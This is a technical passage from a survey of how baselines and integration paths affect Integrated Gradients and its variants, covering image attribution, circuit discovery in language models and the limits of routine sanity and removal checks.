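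The choice of baseline can affect scores about as much as the choice of path. With the Inception network on ImageNet, averaging over two random baselines raised plain IG's score from 0.655 to 0.689, a gain more than half as large as Guided IG's. On all three ImageNet networks, Grad-CAM, an older method that builds a coarse map from a late layer, beat Guided IG with scores of 0.755 to 0.776.

Guided IG keeps completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. It also keeps non-decreasing positivity, because no feature reverses direction. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values also have equal slopes and move together. But a small difference between two features' roles in the function can greatly change their attributions. For x₁ · x₂ + 0.01x₁, with both features going from 0 to 1, x₂ moves first, and the attributions are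 1.01 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the last term is 0.01x₂ instead, x₁ moves first and the attributions are swapped. IG's attributions stay within 0.01 of each other in both cases.

Something like this may explain why Singhi and Kumari found that Guided IG produced very different maps on a GPU and a CPU. The two processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference in slopes can decide which features move first.

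### Why a path that depends on the model breaks linearity

A path method satisfies linearity only if it uses the same path for every model. When the path depends on the model, the path for F + G need not be the path for F or for G. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave the question of additivity open for Guided IG, but two features that both go from 0 to 1 are enough to settle it:

| Model | Moves first | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
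|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁ · x₂ + 2x₁ | x₂ | 3 | 0 |
| G = 3x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 3 |
| F and G added together afterwards | | 3 | 3 |
| F + G explained directly | x₁ | 2 | 4 |

For F alone, the slopes at the start are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so x₂ moves first. F does not change during this move because x₁ is still 0. x₁ then moves with a slope of 3. Adding G raises the starting slope for x₂ to 3, so x₁ moves first instead, with a slope of only 2.

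G doesn't use x₁, yet adding G lowers the attribution to x₁ from 3 to 2. The earlier result by Lundstrom and colleagues showed that linearity and dummy together make a feature's attribution depend only on the slopes in that feature. Without linearity, a bank that adds a penalty for missed payments to its credit model can change the attribution to income, even though income affects the score as before.

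Affine scale invariance is lost too. If x₂ in the last row is measured in units half as large, it goes from 0 to 2 and its slope at the start falls from 3 to 1.5. Now x₂ moves first, and the attributions change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 3. This hardly matters for pixels, which share a scale, but with tabular data, the order in which features move could depend on whether income is in euros or thousands of euros.

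### Building the path and the baseline together

Zhuo and Ge go further and let the model determine the baseline as well. Their method, IG², works backwards from the input:

1. Pick a reference, an example that belongs to a different class.
2. Compute how far apart the input and the reference are in the network's second-to-last layer, where it represents an image just before choosing a class.
3. Change the input by a small step in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
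4. Record the new point and repeat.

The recorded points form the path, and the last one is the baseline. IG² then follows the path in reverse and adds up gradient times change, as usual. Because each change is proportional to a second gradient, the attribution is a sum of products of two gradients, one for the class being explained and one for the distance to the reference.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate this with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the line from (0, 0), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG gives x₁ the whole output of 3. IG² first lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal, then lowers both features until it reaches (0, 1). It gives x₂ some of the credit, which Zhuo and Ge find more intuitive. That credit comes from the path, because IG with (0, 1) as its baseline would still give x₂ nothing. But most of the path zigzags across the points where the two terms are equal, so the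 split can depend on the step size.

In their tests, IG² had large margins over IG with a black baseline. Comparing it with Expected Gradients, using baselines from the other class, gives a better idea of what the new path contributes:

| Test | IG | Expected Gradients | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, agreement with human annotations | 0.536 | 0.666 | 0.805 |
| ImageNet, score after removing top pixels (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
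| Defects on silicon wafers, agreement with known defects | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Synthetic data, faithfulness | 0.349 | 0.596 | 0.610 |

In the last three rows, a straight line from better-chosen baselines performs nearly as well as IG². Only the first row has a large gap that the new path and baseline could explain.

Zhuo and Ge say that their baseline stays close to realistic examples of the other class, but their search only reduces a distance inside the network, and no part of it keeps the image realistic. They borrow the optimisation procedure from adversarial attacks but drop the limit on how far the image may change.

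Zhuo and Ge claim completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but not linearity, and their path can reverse direction. Implementation invariance needs a qualification. If a developer multiplies one value in the second-to-last layer by 10 and divides the weight that follows by 10, the output stays the same for every input. But that value now counts far more in the distance between representations, so the path changes. They avoid this by requiring equivalent networks to have equal representations too, or by measuring the distance at the output.

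### The curved paths in a common test

The Spectral IG paper tested all these methods on the same networks. Its main measure, DiffID, compares how quickly the correct class gains confidence as the top pixels appear with how quickly it loses confidence as they disappear. These are the scores for ResNet18 on ImageNet and on two smaller collections of pets and flowers:

| Method | ImageNet | Pets | Flowers |
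|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |
| EIG (latent space, straight) | 0.150 | 0.342 | 0.187 |
| MIG (latent space, curved) | 0.160 | 0.359 | 0.174 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |

Spectral IG came first in seven of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. Its highlighted pixels fell on the object in 67% of cases, compared with 65% for Blur IG.

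Blur IG starts from a blurred photograph, while IG and Spectral IG start from black. Blur IG's lead over plain IG may therefore come partly from its baseline rather than its path.

The two latent-space methods did no better than IG overall, which is some evidence against the idea that realistic intermediate images lead to better attributions. But the test put both methods at a disadvantage because they started from a black image, which is unlike the photographs, so at least part of each path was bound to be unrealistic.

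A method that does well in one team's tests can also do poorly in another's. IG² clearly beat IG in Zhuo and Ge's experiments but scored below it on the flowers with all three networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared Guided IG with plain IG on six other ImageNet networks. On two of its three measures of fidelity, Guided IG did worse on all six networks, and on the third it did better on only two. All these teams were promoting methods of their own, and the measures have flaws too.

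### Keeping the line but changing the weights

Another group of methods measures slopes at the usual points on the line but combines them differently. Yang and colleagues proposed the first of these, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), in 2023. At each step, IDGI takes the change in the output and divides it among the features in proportion to their squared slopes:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²) · (F(xₖ₊₁) − F(xₖ))

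Here gᵢ is the slope in feature i at xₖ. In the saturated part of the line the output hardly changes, so there is almost nothing to divide among the features. The two background pixels with slopes of +5 and −5 now receive zero instead of 5 and −5. The same rule can apply to the steps of Guided IG or Blur IG.

The method of Myana and colleagues replaces the squared slopes with a softer weighting, in which a temperature τ controls how strongly steep slopes dominate:

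wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the steepest feature, while a very large τ divides each step almost equally among the features. Myana and colleagues found that τ = 3 worked well for several networks.

Neither formula contains the feature's own change, xᵢ − x'ᵢ. This has consequences even in a linear model. Let F = 2x₁ + 3x₂, add an unused feature x₃, and let all three go from 0 to 1:

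| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| IDGI | 1.54 | 3.46 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised, τ = 3 | 0.76 | 4.04 | 0.20 |

The model is additive, so every path method gives attributions of 2, 3 and 0. IDGI exaggerates the larger weight by squaring it. The entropy-regularised method violates the dummy axiom because exp(0) is 1, so a feature the model never uses gets a nonzero attribution. Both methods break linearity and affine scale invariance. They also assign attribution to features that didn't change. If x₁ stays at 0 while x₂ goes from 0 to 1, the output increases by 3, and IDGI attributes 0.92 of those 3 units to x₁.

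Completeness holds by construction because the attributions at each step add up to exactly the change in output over that step. The total therefore equals the difference in output between the baseline and the input even with only two steps, so users can no longer detect too few steps by checking the sum.

Singhi and Kumari tried to reproduce the IDGI results on ten networks, using 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each. They applied IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, and had to write much of the evaluation code themselves. Their results mostly matched the original claim that IDGI improves the scores of all three methods. But when they varied the number of steps from 8 to 128, IDGI was more sensitive to the change than the three methods alone. The squared-slope rule approximates the model as linear within each step, which is accurate only if the steps are short.

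Myana and colleagues report that their method's biggest gains are in stability. They added small random changes to 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest resulting change in the attribution map. For ResNet101, it was 0.69 with IG, 0.01 with IDGI and 0.00009 with their method. Part of this difference reflects the scale of the attribution values. When changes were measured relative to the map and the input, the values were 30.3, 18.7 and 1.07, still a clear improvement. A map that gave every pixel the same share would also be very stable, and Myana and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. In tests of fidelity, their method was only 0.44% ahead of the strongest competing methods on average.

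### What each family gives up

The table lists which of IG's properties each method guarantees. The entries for the last two methods apply when the points lie on the straight line.

| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry-preserving | Non-decreasing positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blur IG, Spectral IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Latent-space paths | If endpoints are exact | Yes | Yes | No | No |
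| Guided IG | Yes | Yes | No | If tied features move together | Yes |
| IG² | Yes | Yes | No | If the inner layer is symmetric too | No |
| IDGI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularised | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of adaptive paths can reply that losing linearity matters little. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out, when discussing symmetry, that in practice people always explain one given function. This applies equally to linearity, because someone who wants to know why a network detected a tumour rarely needs the explanation to agree with those for two other networks whose outputs add up to its own. Slopes measured at impossible inputs, however, can distort the explanation that person does need. Zhuo and Ge likewise argue that people will find it hard to trust a comparison with a combination of features unlike anything the model has seen.

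This is a good argument for realistic intermediate points, but a weaker one for paths that depend on the model. Guided IG and IG² give up linearity without ensuring that the points on their paths are realistic. A photograph in which a tenth of the pixels have changed and the rest are still black may be less realistic than a dim one. The latent-space methods are designed to make intermediate points realistic, and they keep linearity because the generative model is the same whichever model the user explains. However, they give up symmetry and non-decreasing positivity, and they depend on what the generative model has learned to generate.

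## Baselines and paths for activations inside a network

The same integral can attribute an output to quantities inside the network instead of to its inputs. A deep network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. To attribute the output to one layer's activations, we treat them as the features and the part of the network after that layer as the function F. To explain a later activation instead of the output, we define F as the function that computes that activation.

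Researchers use these attributions to look for circuits, the small parts of a network that together carry out a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. They still have to choose a baseline and a path, and there are more options for both inside a network than at its input.

### A straight line that becomes a curve

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use ordinary IG to define a hidden unit's conductance, the amount of attribution that passes through that unit. By the chain rule, the output's derivative with respect to an input feature is a sum with one term for each unit in a layer. Each term multiplies the output's derivative with respect to the unit by the unit's derivative with respect to the feature. To compute a unit's conductance, they keep only that unit's term in the IG formula and sum the results over all input features.

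Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this simplifies to

Condⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂yⱼ(y(t)) · dyⱼ/dt dt

where yⱼ(t) is the activation of unit j when the input is a fraction t of the way along its straight line. This is the general path integral again, with activations as the features. The path is whatever the activations do while the input moves, and in most networks they trace a curve.

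For example, a network might have one input x, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden units, a = x and b = ReLU(2x − 1). The output is a · b, so it also goes from 0 to 1. As x rises, a rises steadily, while b stays at 0 until x reaches ½ and then rises to 1. Integrating along this curve gives a an attribution of ¼ and b an attribution of ¾. On a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a and b rise together and each gets ½.

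The straight line passes through a = ½, b = ½, which this network can't produce, because b is 0 whenever a is ½. The curve contains only activations that some input produces, although those inputs may be unrealistic blends. The change-of-basis argument, which assumes that a layer's axes are arbitrary, favours the straight line between activations. There is better reason to use the curve when the goal is to learn how the input's change travelled through the network.

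Conductance is the method for internal neurons, mentioned earlier, whose paths can reverse direction. The conductances in any single layer that carries the whole signal sum to F(x) − F(x').

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, groups of units that each detect one pattern across the image. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off filters one after another, starting with the highest conductance, until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 filters on average. They also measured how much the score dropped when each filter was switched off alone. This drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with the filter's activation times the slope at the input. They argue that the test favours activation times slope, because removing one filter at a time is close to measuring a slope.

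Another test used small classifiers trained on a few selected filters. With five filters chosen by conductance, average accuracy over four tasks was 69%, compared with 57% for filters chosen by activation times slope. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%.

Integration doesn't always help, though. Shrikumar and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits and found the 10% of a layer's units whose activations differed most from their values for a black image. They reset those units to their black-image values and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the units' attributions. In the second layer they tested, the average error was 255.5 with conductance and 255.3 with a single slope. They warn against generalising from this result, because a single slope can fail badly when the network saturates.

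### Three baselines for one sentence

With conductance, the baseline is still an input, and the network computes the baseline activations from it. When the straight path runs between activations instead, users can choose the baseline activations directly. Common choices are zero, the mean over a dataset, and the activations on a contrasting prompt.

A language model should continue the sentence "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul handed the keys to" with "Anna". If we replace the second "Paul" with "Laura", the model has little reason to prefer Anna to Paul. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 sentences of this kind. On average, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.80 in the original sentences and by only 0.03 after the swap.

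Now suppose, purely for illustration, that three hidden units each add their activation to the model's score for "Anna". The first is always on, the second responds when a person's name is due, and the third responds when "Paul" has appeared twice:

| Unit | Activation on the sentence | Mean over ordinary text | Activation after the swap | Attribution from zero | Attribution from the mean | Attribution from the swap |
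|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A name is due | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "Paul" appeared twice | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 4.9 | 2 |

With a zero baseline, the attributions explain how the score differs from what it would be with these units set to zero. The always-on unit gets a third of the total, although it carries no information about this sentence. Using the mean as the baseline removes that unit's contribution and shows what distinguishes the sentence from ordinary text. Using the swapped prompt also removes the contribution of everything the two sentences share, leaving only the effect of repeating "Paul".

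A baseline of zero may be an activation that the unit never takes, the same problem the zero vector has as a baseline for input text. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that setting activations to zero can push a model outside its normal range and break it, even when the units are unimportant.

The mean depends on the dataset. If every text in the dataset ends where a name should come next, the second unit's mean is 4 and its attribution falls to zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this kind of mean when they test a circuit. They interpret the model with all its activations set to the mean as having information about the task but not about the specific example.

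A contrasting prompt can be used only if someone can write one, and the choice of prompt affects what the attribution measures. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, includes multiple-choice questions whose contrasting prompts change the answer letters or the order of the answers. A unit that represents the facts behind the answer may have nearly the same activation in both prompts and so receive almost no attribution, while units that represent the letters receive a lot. According to *MIB*, the contrasting input largely defines the task, so the benchmark supplies a fixed one for every example. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on this benchmark, keeps the same fixed pairs.

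### Totals that do not match across layers

Tracing an output back through several layers requires a baseline for each layer. Apollo Research points out that using the mean activation as the baseline at every layer causes a problem, because the mean of a later layer is generally not what the network computes from the mean of an earlier one.

Suppose unit a is −1 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half. The next layer has one unit, b = ReLU(a), which is also the network's output. The mean of a is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0. But b is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, so its mean is ½.

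On a prompt where a is 1, the output is 1. The attribution to a is 1 when the baseline is the mean of a, but the attribution to b is ½ when the baseline is the mean of b. The totals for the two layers differ by a factor of two, even though the whole signal passes from a to b and each total satisfies completeness for its own baseline.

Zero can have the same defect. A sigmoid turns 0 into ½, so a layer of zeros doesn't produce zeros in the next layer. Apollo Research sometimes treats a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its results, as one more activation with a fixed value. It's then unclear whether the baseline should set that value to zero too.

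Baseline activations from a single run of the network avoid the problem, because the network computes each layer's baseline from the layer before. A contrasting prompt provides such baselines, as does conductance with any baseline input. One could also set the first layer to its mean and let the network compute the rest, but the later baselines would not be means.

Consistency is a good reason to prefer such a run when the totals have to match, but it doesn't determine which run to use. Apollo Research had no principled way to choose a baseline and, for simplicity, used zero in most of its explanation.

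### Finding circuits with fewer runs

The most direct way to find a circuit is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces one activation with its value on the contrasting prompt, and measures how much the output changes. Each replacement needs a separate run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (connections between its main components), so testing each one on many prompts takes a long time.

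Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one gradient computation. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the difference in u's activation between the two prompts by the slope at v's input, measured on the original prompt. Because EAP uses the slope at a single point, it fails in the same way as the input gradient did in the first ReLU example.

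*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the results of activation patching. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. Judging by the fitted line, they were also about twice as large as the measured effects, so a single slope can exaggerate an effect as well as miss it.

Marks and colleagues replace the single slope with the average slope along a straight line between activations. They use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The line runs from a feature's value on the contrasting prompt to its value on the original one, in 10 steps. When there is no contrasting prompt, the baseline is zero, which has a clear meaning for these features because most of them are inactive on most prompts.

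If one feature moved alone while everything else kept its original value, the integral would exactly equal the effect of replacing that feature. Marks and colleagues save time by computing the slopes for many features in parallel, as long as none of them depends on another. Features in different layers depend on each other, so the calculation has to go layer by layer and takes more computation in deeper networks.

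In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the slope at a single point accurately estimated the effects of most features. It underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the network, where Marks and colleagues found that averaging slopes along the line significantly improved the estimates. This pattern is plausible because an early change passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output.

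Hanna and colleagues put the line between the two prompts instead. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the vectors that represent the prompts' tokens, runs the model on each blend and averages the slopes:

score(u → v) = (z'ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ(x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1, …, m

Here x is the original prompt and x' the contrasting one, zᵤ and z'ᵤ are u's activations on them, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is the slope of the loss L with respect to v's input. L rises as the model does worse. One set of runs covers the whole network, so each layer doesn't need an extra pass.

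This is close to conductance, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out a difference. Conductance multiplies the slope at each step by the unit's change in that step. EAP-IG averages the slopes first and then multiplies by the unit's total change, which is equivalent only if the unit changes at a steady rate. The network with a = x and b = ReLU(2x − 1) shows what each rule does:

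| Rule | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Straight line between activations, units moving together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average slope between the inputs, times total change (as in EAP-IG) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Slope at the input, times total change (as in EAP) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacing one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row doesn't satisfy completeness because b changes only in the second half of the path, where its slope is steepest, and the average doesn't account for this. In this example, the single slope matches direct replacement exactly, while the three integrals don't. The effects of separate replacements need not add up to the total, just as with removing input features one at a time.

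### How accurate the circuits are

A circuit needs only the important edges, so Hanna and colleagues judge their method by the circuits it finds. They keep the circuit's edges at their values from the original prompt and set all other edges to their values from the contrasting prompt. They then measure faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model on the contrasting prompt.

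They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small, with these results:

- **Choosing the right name.** EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.
- **Gender stereotypes about professions.** EAP and EAP-IG did somewhat worse than activation patching in circuits of up to 500 edges.
- **Completing a range of years.** EAP-IG was about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits.
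- **Naming a capital's country.** EAP-IG was at least 0.2 ahead at every size.
- **Making a verb agree with its subject.** EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge near the input.
- **Naming the category of a thing.** A version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, when EAP was only halfway there.

That version used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. EAP can't use this measure because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original prompt, so all its slopes there are zero too. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often judge circuits by KL divergence as well, so using it for attribution has the advantage of optimising directly for the test. This also makes a good score weaker evidence that the circuit is right in any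 other sense.

EAP-IG generally ranked the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit, more accurately than EAP did, but it ranked the full set less accurately. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from activation patching on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, though, so the gains don't come from better estimates of each edge's effect.

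Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have been enough, far fewer than IG usually needs for inputs. They suggest that ranking edges doesn't require an accurate integral, and that two prompts differing in one word are much closer than a photograph and a black image.

They also tried averaging only the slopes at the two ends of the path. EAP-IG beat this shortcut on just one of the six tasks, verb agreement. Interpolating activations, as Marks and colleagues do, worked about as well as interpolating prompts. In these tests, most of the improvement over EAP came from adding the second endpoint, and the path between the endpoints mattered little.

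### Results on larger language models

Researchers were still using EAP-IG in 2026, for example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, but results on a larger model show less benefit from the integral.

Arora and colleagues compile results from *MIB* for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and add their own method, RelP. The measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better:

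| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, dataset mean as baseline | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP, contrasting prompt as baseline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, line between prompts | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, line between activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
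| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Changing only the baseline, from the dataset mean to the contrasting prompt, nearly halves EAP's average error. But the test favours this change because it fills in the missing edges with activations from the same contrasting prompts. We can't tell from this comparison how the two baselines would rank if the test used means instead.

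The path also matters here, unlike in GPT-2 small. The line between prompts has an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the line between activations. Almost all of the difference comes from the science questions. Neither line has a lower average error than the single slope.

RelP needs only one gradient computation because it changes the model before taking the gradient. It freezes some nonlinear parts of the network at their values for the original prompt, including the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. The remaining steps are linear or simple products, and RelP halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply so that credit isn't counted twice. Every path would give the same attributions for the linear steps.

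Arora and colleagues ran a finer-grained test of verb agreement, again on Llama 3.1, in which they attributed the output to single units. RelP did better than IG with 10 steps in almost all settings, and about 200 units were enough for a nearly perfect circuit. In the table above, they reported only the best-performing variant of RelP, which may slightly overstate its performance.

RelP still needs a baseline, because it multiplies each slope by the unit's difference from its baseline value. Arora and colleagues take that value from the contrasting prompt when they have one and use zero otherwise. Because RelP freezes the attention weights between tokens, it gives no credit to a unit that affects the output only by changing which earlier words the model draws on. In the sentence about Anna and Paul, it could miss a unit that turns the model's attention away from the repeated name.

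## Why a slanted choice goes unnoticed, and how to test for it

People who compute attributions usually check that they sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, that adding more steps doesn't change them, and that the attribution map looks sensible. An explanation can pass all these checks even if the baseline slants it, because none of them compares the baseline with an alternative.

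A model small enough to work through by hand shows this. It scores photographs for a species of bird with a pale head and dark wings, using the brightness of each part from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

F = 10 · head − 10 · wings

In one photograph the head has a brightness of 0.8 and the wings 0.1, so the score is 7. With three uniform images as baselines, IG gives:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to head | Attribution to wings | Total |
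|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| White (1) | 0 | −2 | 9 | 7 |

With the black baseline, the head accounts for more than the whole score and the wings count slightly against the bird. With the white baseline, the wings account for more than the whole score and the head counts against it.

### What the routine checks measure

The attributions sum to the gap in every row because the proof of completeness holds for every baseline and path. Sarpong and Commey call the completeness check trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by construction. All three baselines also have the recommended score of zero.

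In deep networks, the check still shows whether there are enough steps, but adding steps makes a slanted explanation more precise without reducing the slant. In the bird model, one step is exact for all three baselines.

Researchers also use a sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers. If the attributions hardly change, they reveal little about what the network learned. Sarpong and Commey report that IG generally passes, but they consider the check necessary but not sufficient. The check also doesn't help us choose a baseline. If we replace the bird model's weights with 3 and 5, the attributions change under all three baselines, so all three pass.

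The check can also raise a false alarm. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee scattered noise whose intensity encoded the correct answer across images of handwritten digits. A trained network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained network then produced similar attribution maps.

A sensible-looking map is weak evidence too, because it may mostly show how the image differs from the baseline. Suppose a photograph shows a pale bird (brightness 0.9) on a dark background (brightness 0.1), and the network's slopes are equally steep at every pixel. With a black baseline, the attributions are nine times as large on the bird as on the background, so the map shows a clear bird. A white baseline reverses that ratio. Both patterns come entirely from the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

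### Removal tests and their filler

Removal tests delete the highest-ranked features and measure how far the output falls. The tester has to choose a filler, the value that replaces each deleted feature, although these tests seem more independent because they run the model on changed inputs.

For the bird photograph, the results depend on the filler as follows:

| Filler | Fall in score without the head | Fall in score without the wings |
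|---|---|---|
| Black | 8 | −1 |
| Mid-grey | 3 | 4 |
| White | −2 | 9 |

These are the same attributions as in the first table. In a linear model, replacing feature i with a filler value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is also the feature's IG attribution when rᵢ is its baseline value. A tester who fills with black concludes that the black baseline identified the right feature, and one who fills with white concludes the same about the white baseline, because each test repeats the comparison that produced the explanation. Mid-grey isn't an impartial filler either, since it ranks the wings first, as the white baseline does.

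In a deep network the match is no longer exact, but a similar bias can remain. This may explain why the blurred baseline did well when Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee removed pixels by blurring them. Insertion tests have the same problem, because they add the highest-ranked pixels to an uninformative image and the result depends on which image they start from. Sarpong and Commey say that both tests' main limitation is how strongly they depend on the baseline.

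Testers can reveal the bias by scoring the explanations from every baseline with every filler. If an explanation scores well only when its own baseline is the filler, the score is weak evidence of its quality. The comparison alone can't determine which baseline is best, because someone still has to decide which filler best represents a missing feature.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after removing the features, a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). If accuracy falls much more than it does after removing random features, the explanation found useful features. The filler's value probably matters less here, because the new network can learn to ignore it. But the test measures what a new network can learn, not what the original one used. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give an example in which two features are highly correlated and the original network uses only the first.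 An explanation that credits the first is correct, yet removing that feature barely affects the retrained network, because it uses the second instead.

### Judging an explanation by its error

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the baseline. They compare an explanation to a statement about a car's speed, which means nothing without something stationary to measure it against. They point out that multiplying a value by its gradient also involves a baseline, because the product is IG with one step and a baseline of zero.

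Some of these methods use activations from the middle of a network, so their implicit baseline is a layer of zeros, and nobody knows which image, if any, would produce it. Cui and Fan instead compute the layer's baseline activations from a baseline image, as conductance does.

They also reject the advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. DETR still returns boxes and scores when given a black image. A box coordinate has no obvious neutral value, and finding an image that produces a chosen coordinate would be very hard. They think the near-zero rule appears to work for image classifiers only because the final step pushes most class probabilities towards zero. The user should therefore choose the baseline from the input alone and explain how the model's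 output for the input differs from its output for that baseline.

This is a good argument against requiring a near-zero score. Users can interpret any gap if they know the output at both the baseline and the input. The score still matters when the question is about a particular output, such as why a patient's risk differs from the average.

Cui and Fan's proposed measure of quality is less helpful. They would judge an explanation by its attribution error, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in output those attributions should explain. They reject removal tests, partly because a child needs both parents, so removing each in turn would give each all the credit. They also object to comparing maps with human annotations, since the network may have learned something else.

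They tested this on 1,194 photographs, using 256 steps at first and 2,000 for images with large errors. For DETR's class probabilities, the error was 0.98 with ODAM (an existing single-step method), 0.27 with IG on features from an early part of the network, and 0.03 with IG on features closer to the output. The last result is plausible because fewer nonlinear operations remain between those features and the output, which makes the integral easier to approximate.

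But the attribution error is the same quantity as in the completeness check. It can show that one step is too few, but with enough steps it approaches zero for every baseline. All three explanations of the bird photograph have an error of exactly zero. Cui and Fan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their method and ODAM shouldn't be compared because their baselines differ.

### What zero means in software

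Users who don't specify a baseline often get zero, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the default in many implementations. What zero represents depends on how the developers prepared the data. Cui and Fan use "all-zero" and "completely black" interchangeably, but the two are the same only if black pixels still have the value zero when they reach the network.

Suppose developers normalise images by subtracting an average brightness of 0.45 and dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25. Black then becomes (0 − 0.45)/0.25 = −1.8, while zero represents a brightness of 0.45, a medium grey. For colour images, they usually do this for each channel, so zero is the average colour.

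If the bird model received normalised images, an all-zero baseline would give the head and the wings 3.5 each. A user who thought this baseline was black would report that the two parts matter equally, although a black baseline gives the head 8 and the wings −1. The attributions sum to 7 either way, so the completeness check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The same ambiguity affects advice about baselines. Sarpong and Commey say a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead, but on normalised images, zero is the average image.

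In tables, zero can mean different things in different columns. If developers normalise income but leave home ownership as 0 or 1, an all-zero baseline represents an applicant with an average income who doesn't own a home. Higgs and colleagues note that the Lorenz-63 system never visits the state that is all zeros in the original units.

Users can avoid these mistakes by writing the baseline in the original units and preparing it the same way as the input. They should also convert the final baseline back to those units and look at it, because an unexpected grey image is easier to notice than a row of zeros in the code.

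### Choosing a baseline after seeing the maps

Even a well-understood baseline can mislead if someone chose it for its result. A researcher who expects the bird's head to matter could try all three baselines, prefer the black one and publish only that map. Another who expects the wings to matter could do the same with white. Both could do this with correct calculations and defensible baselines.

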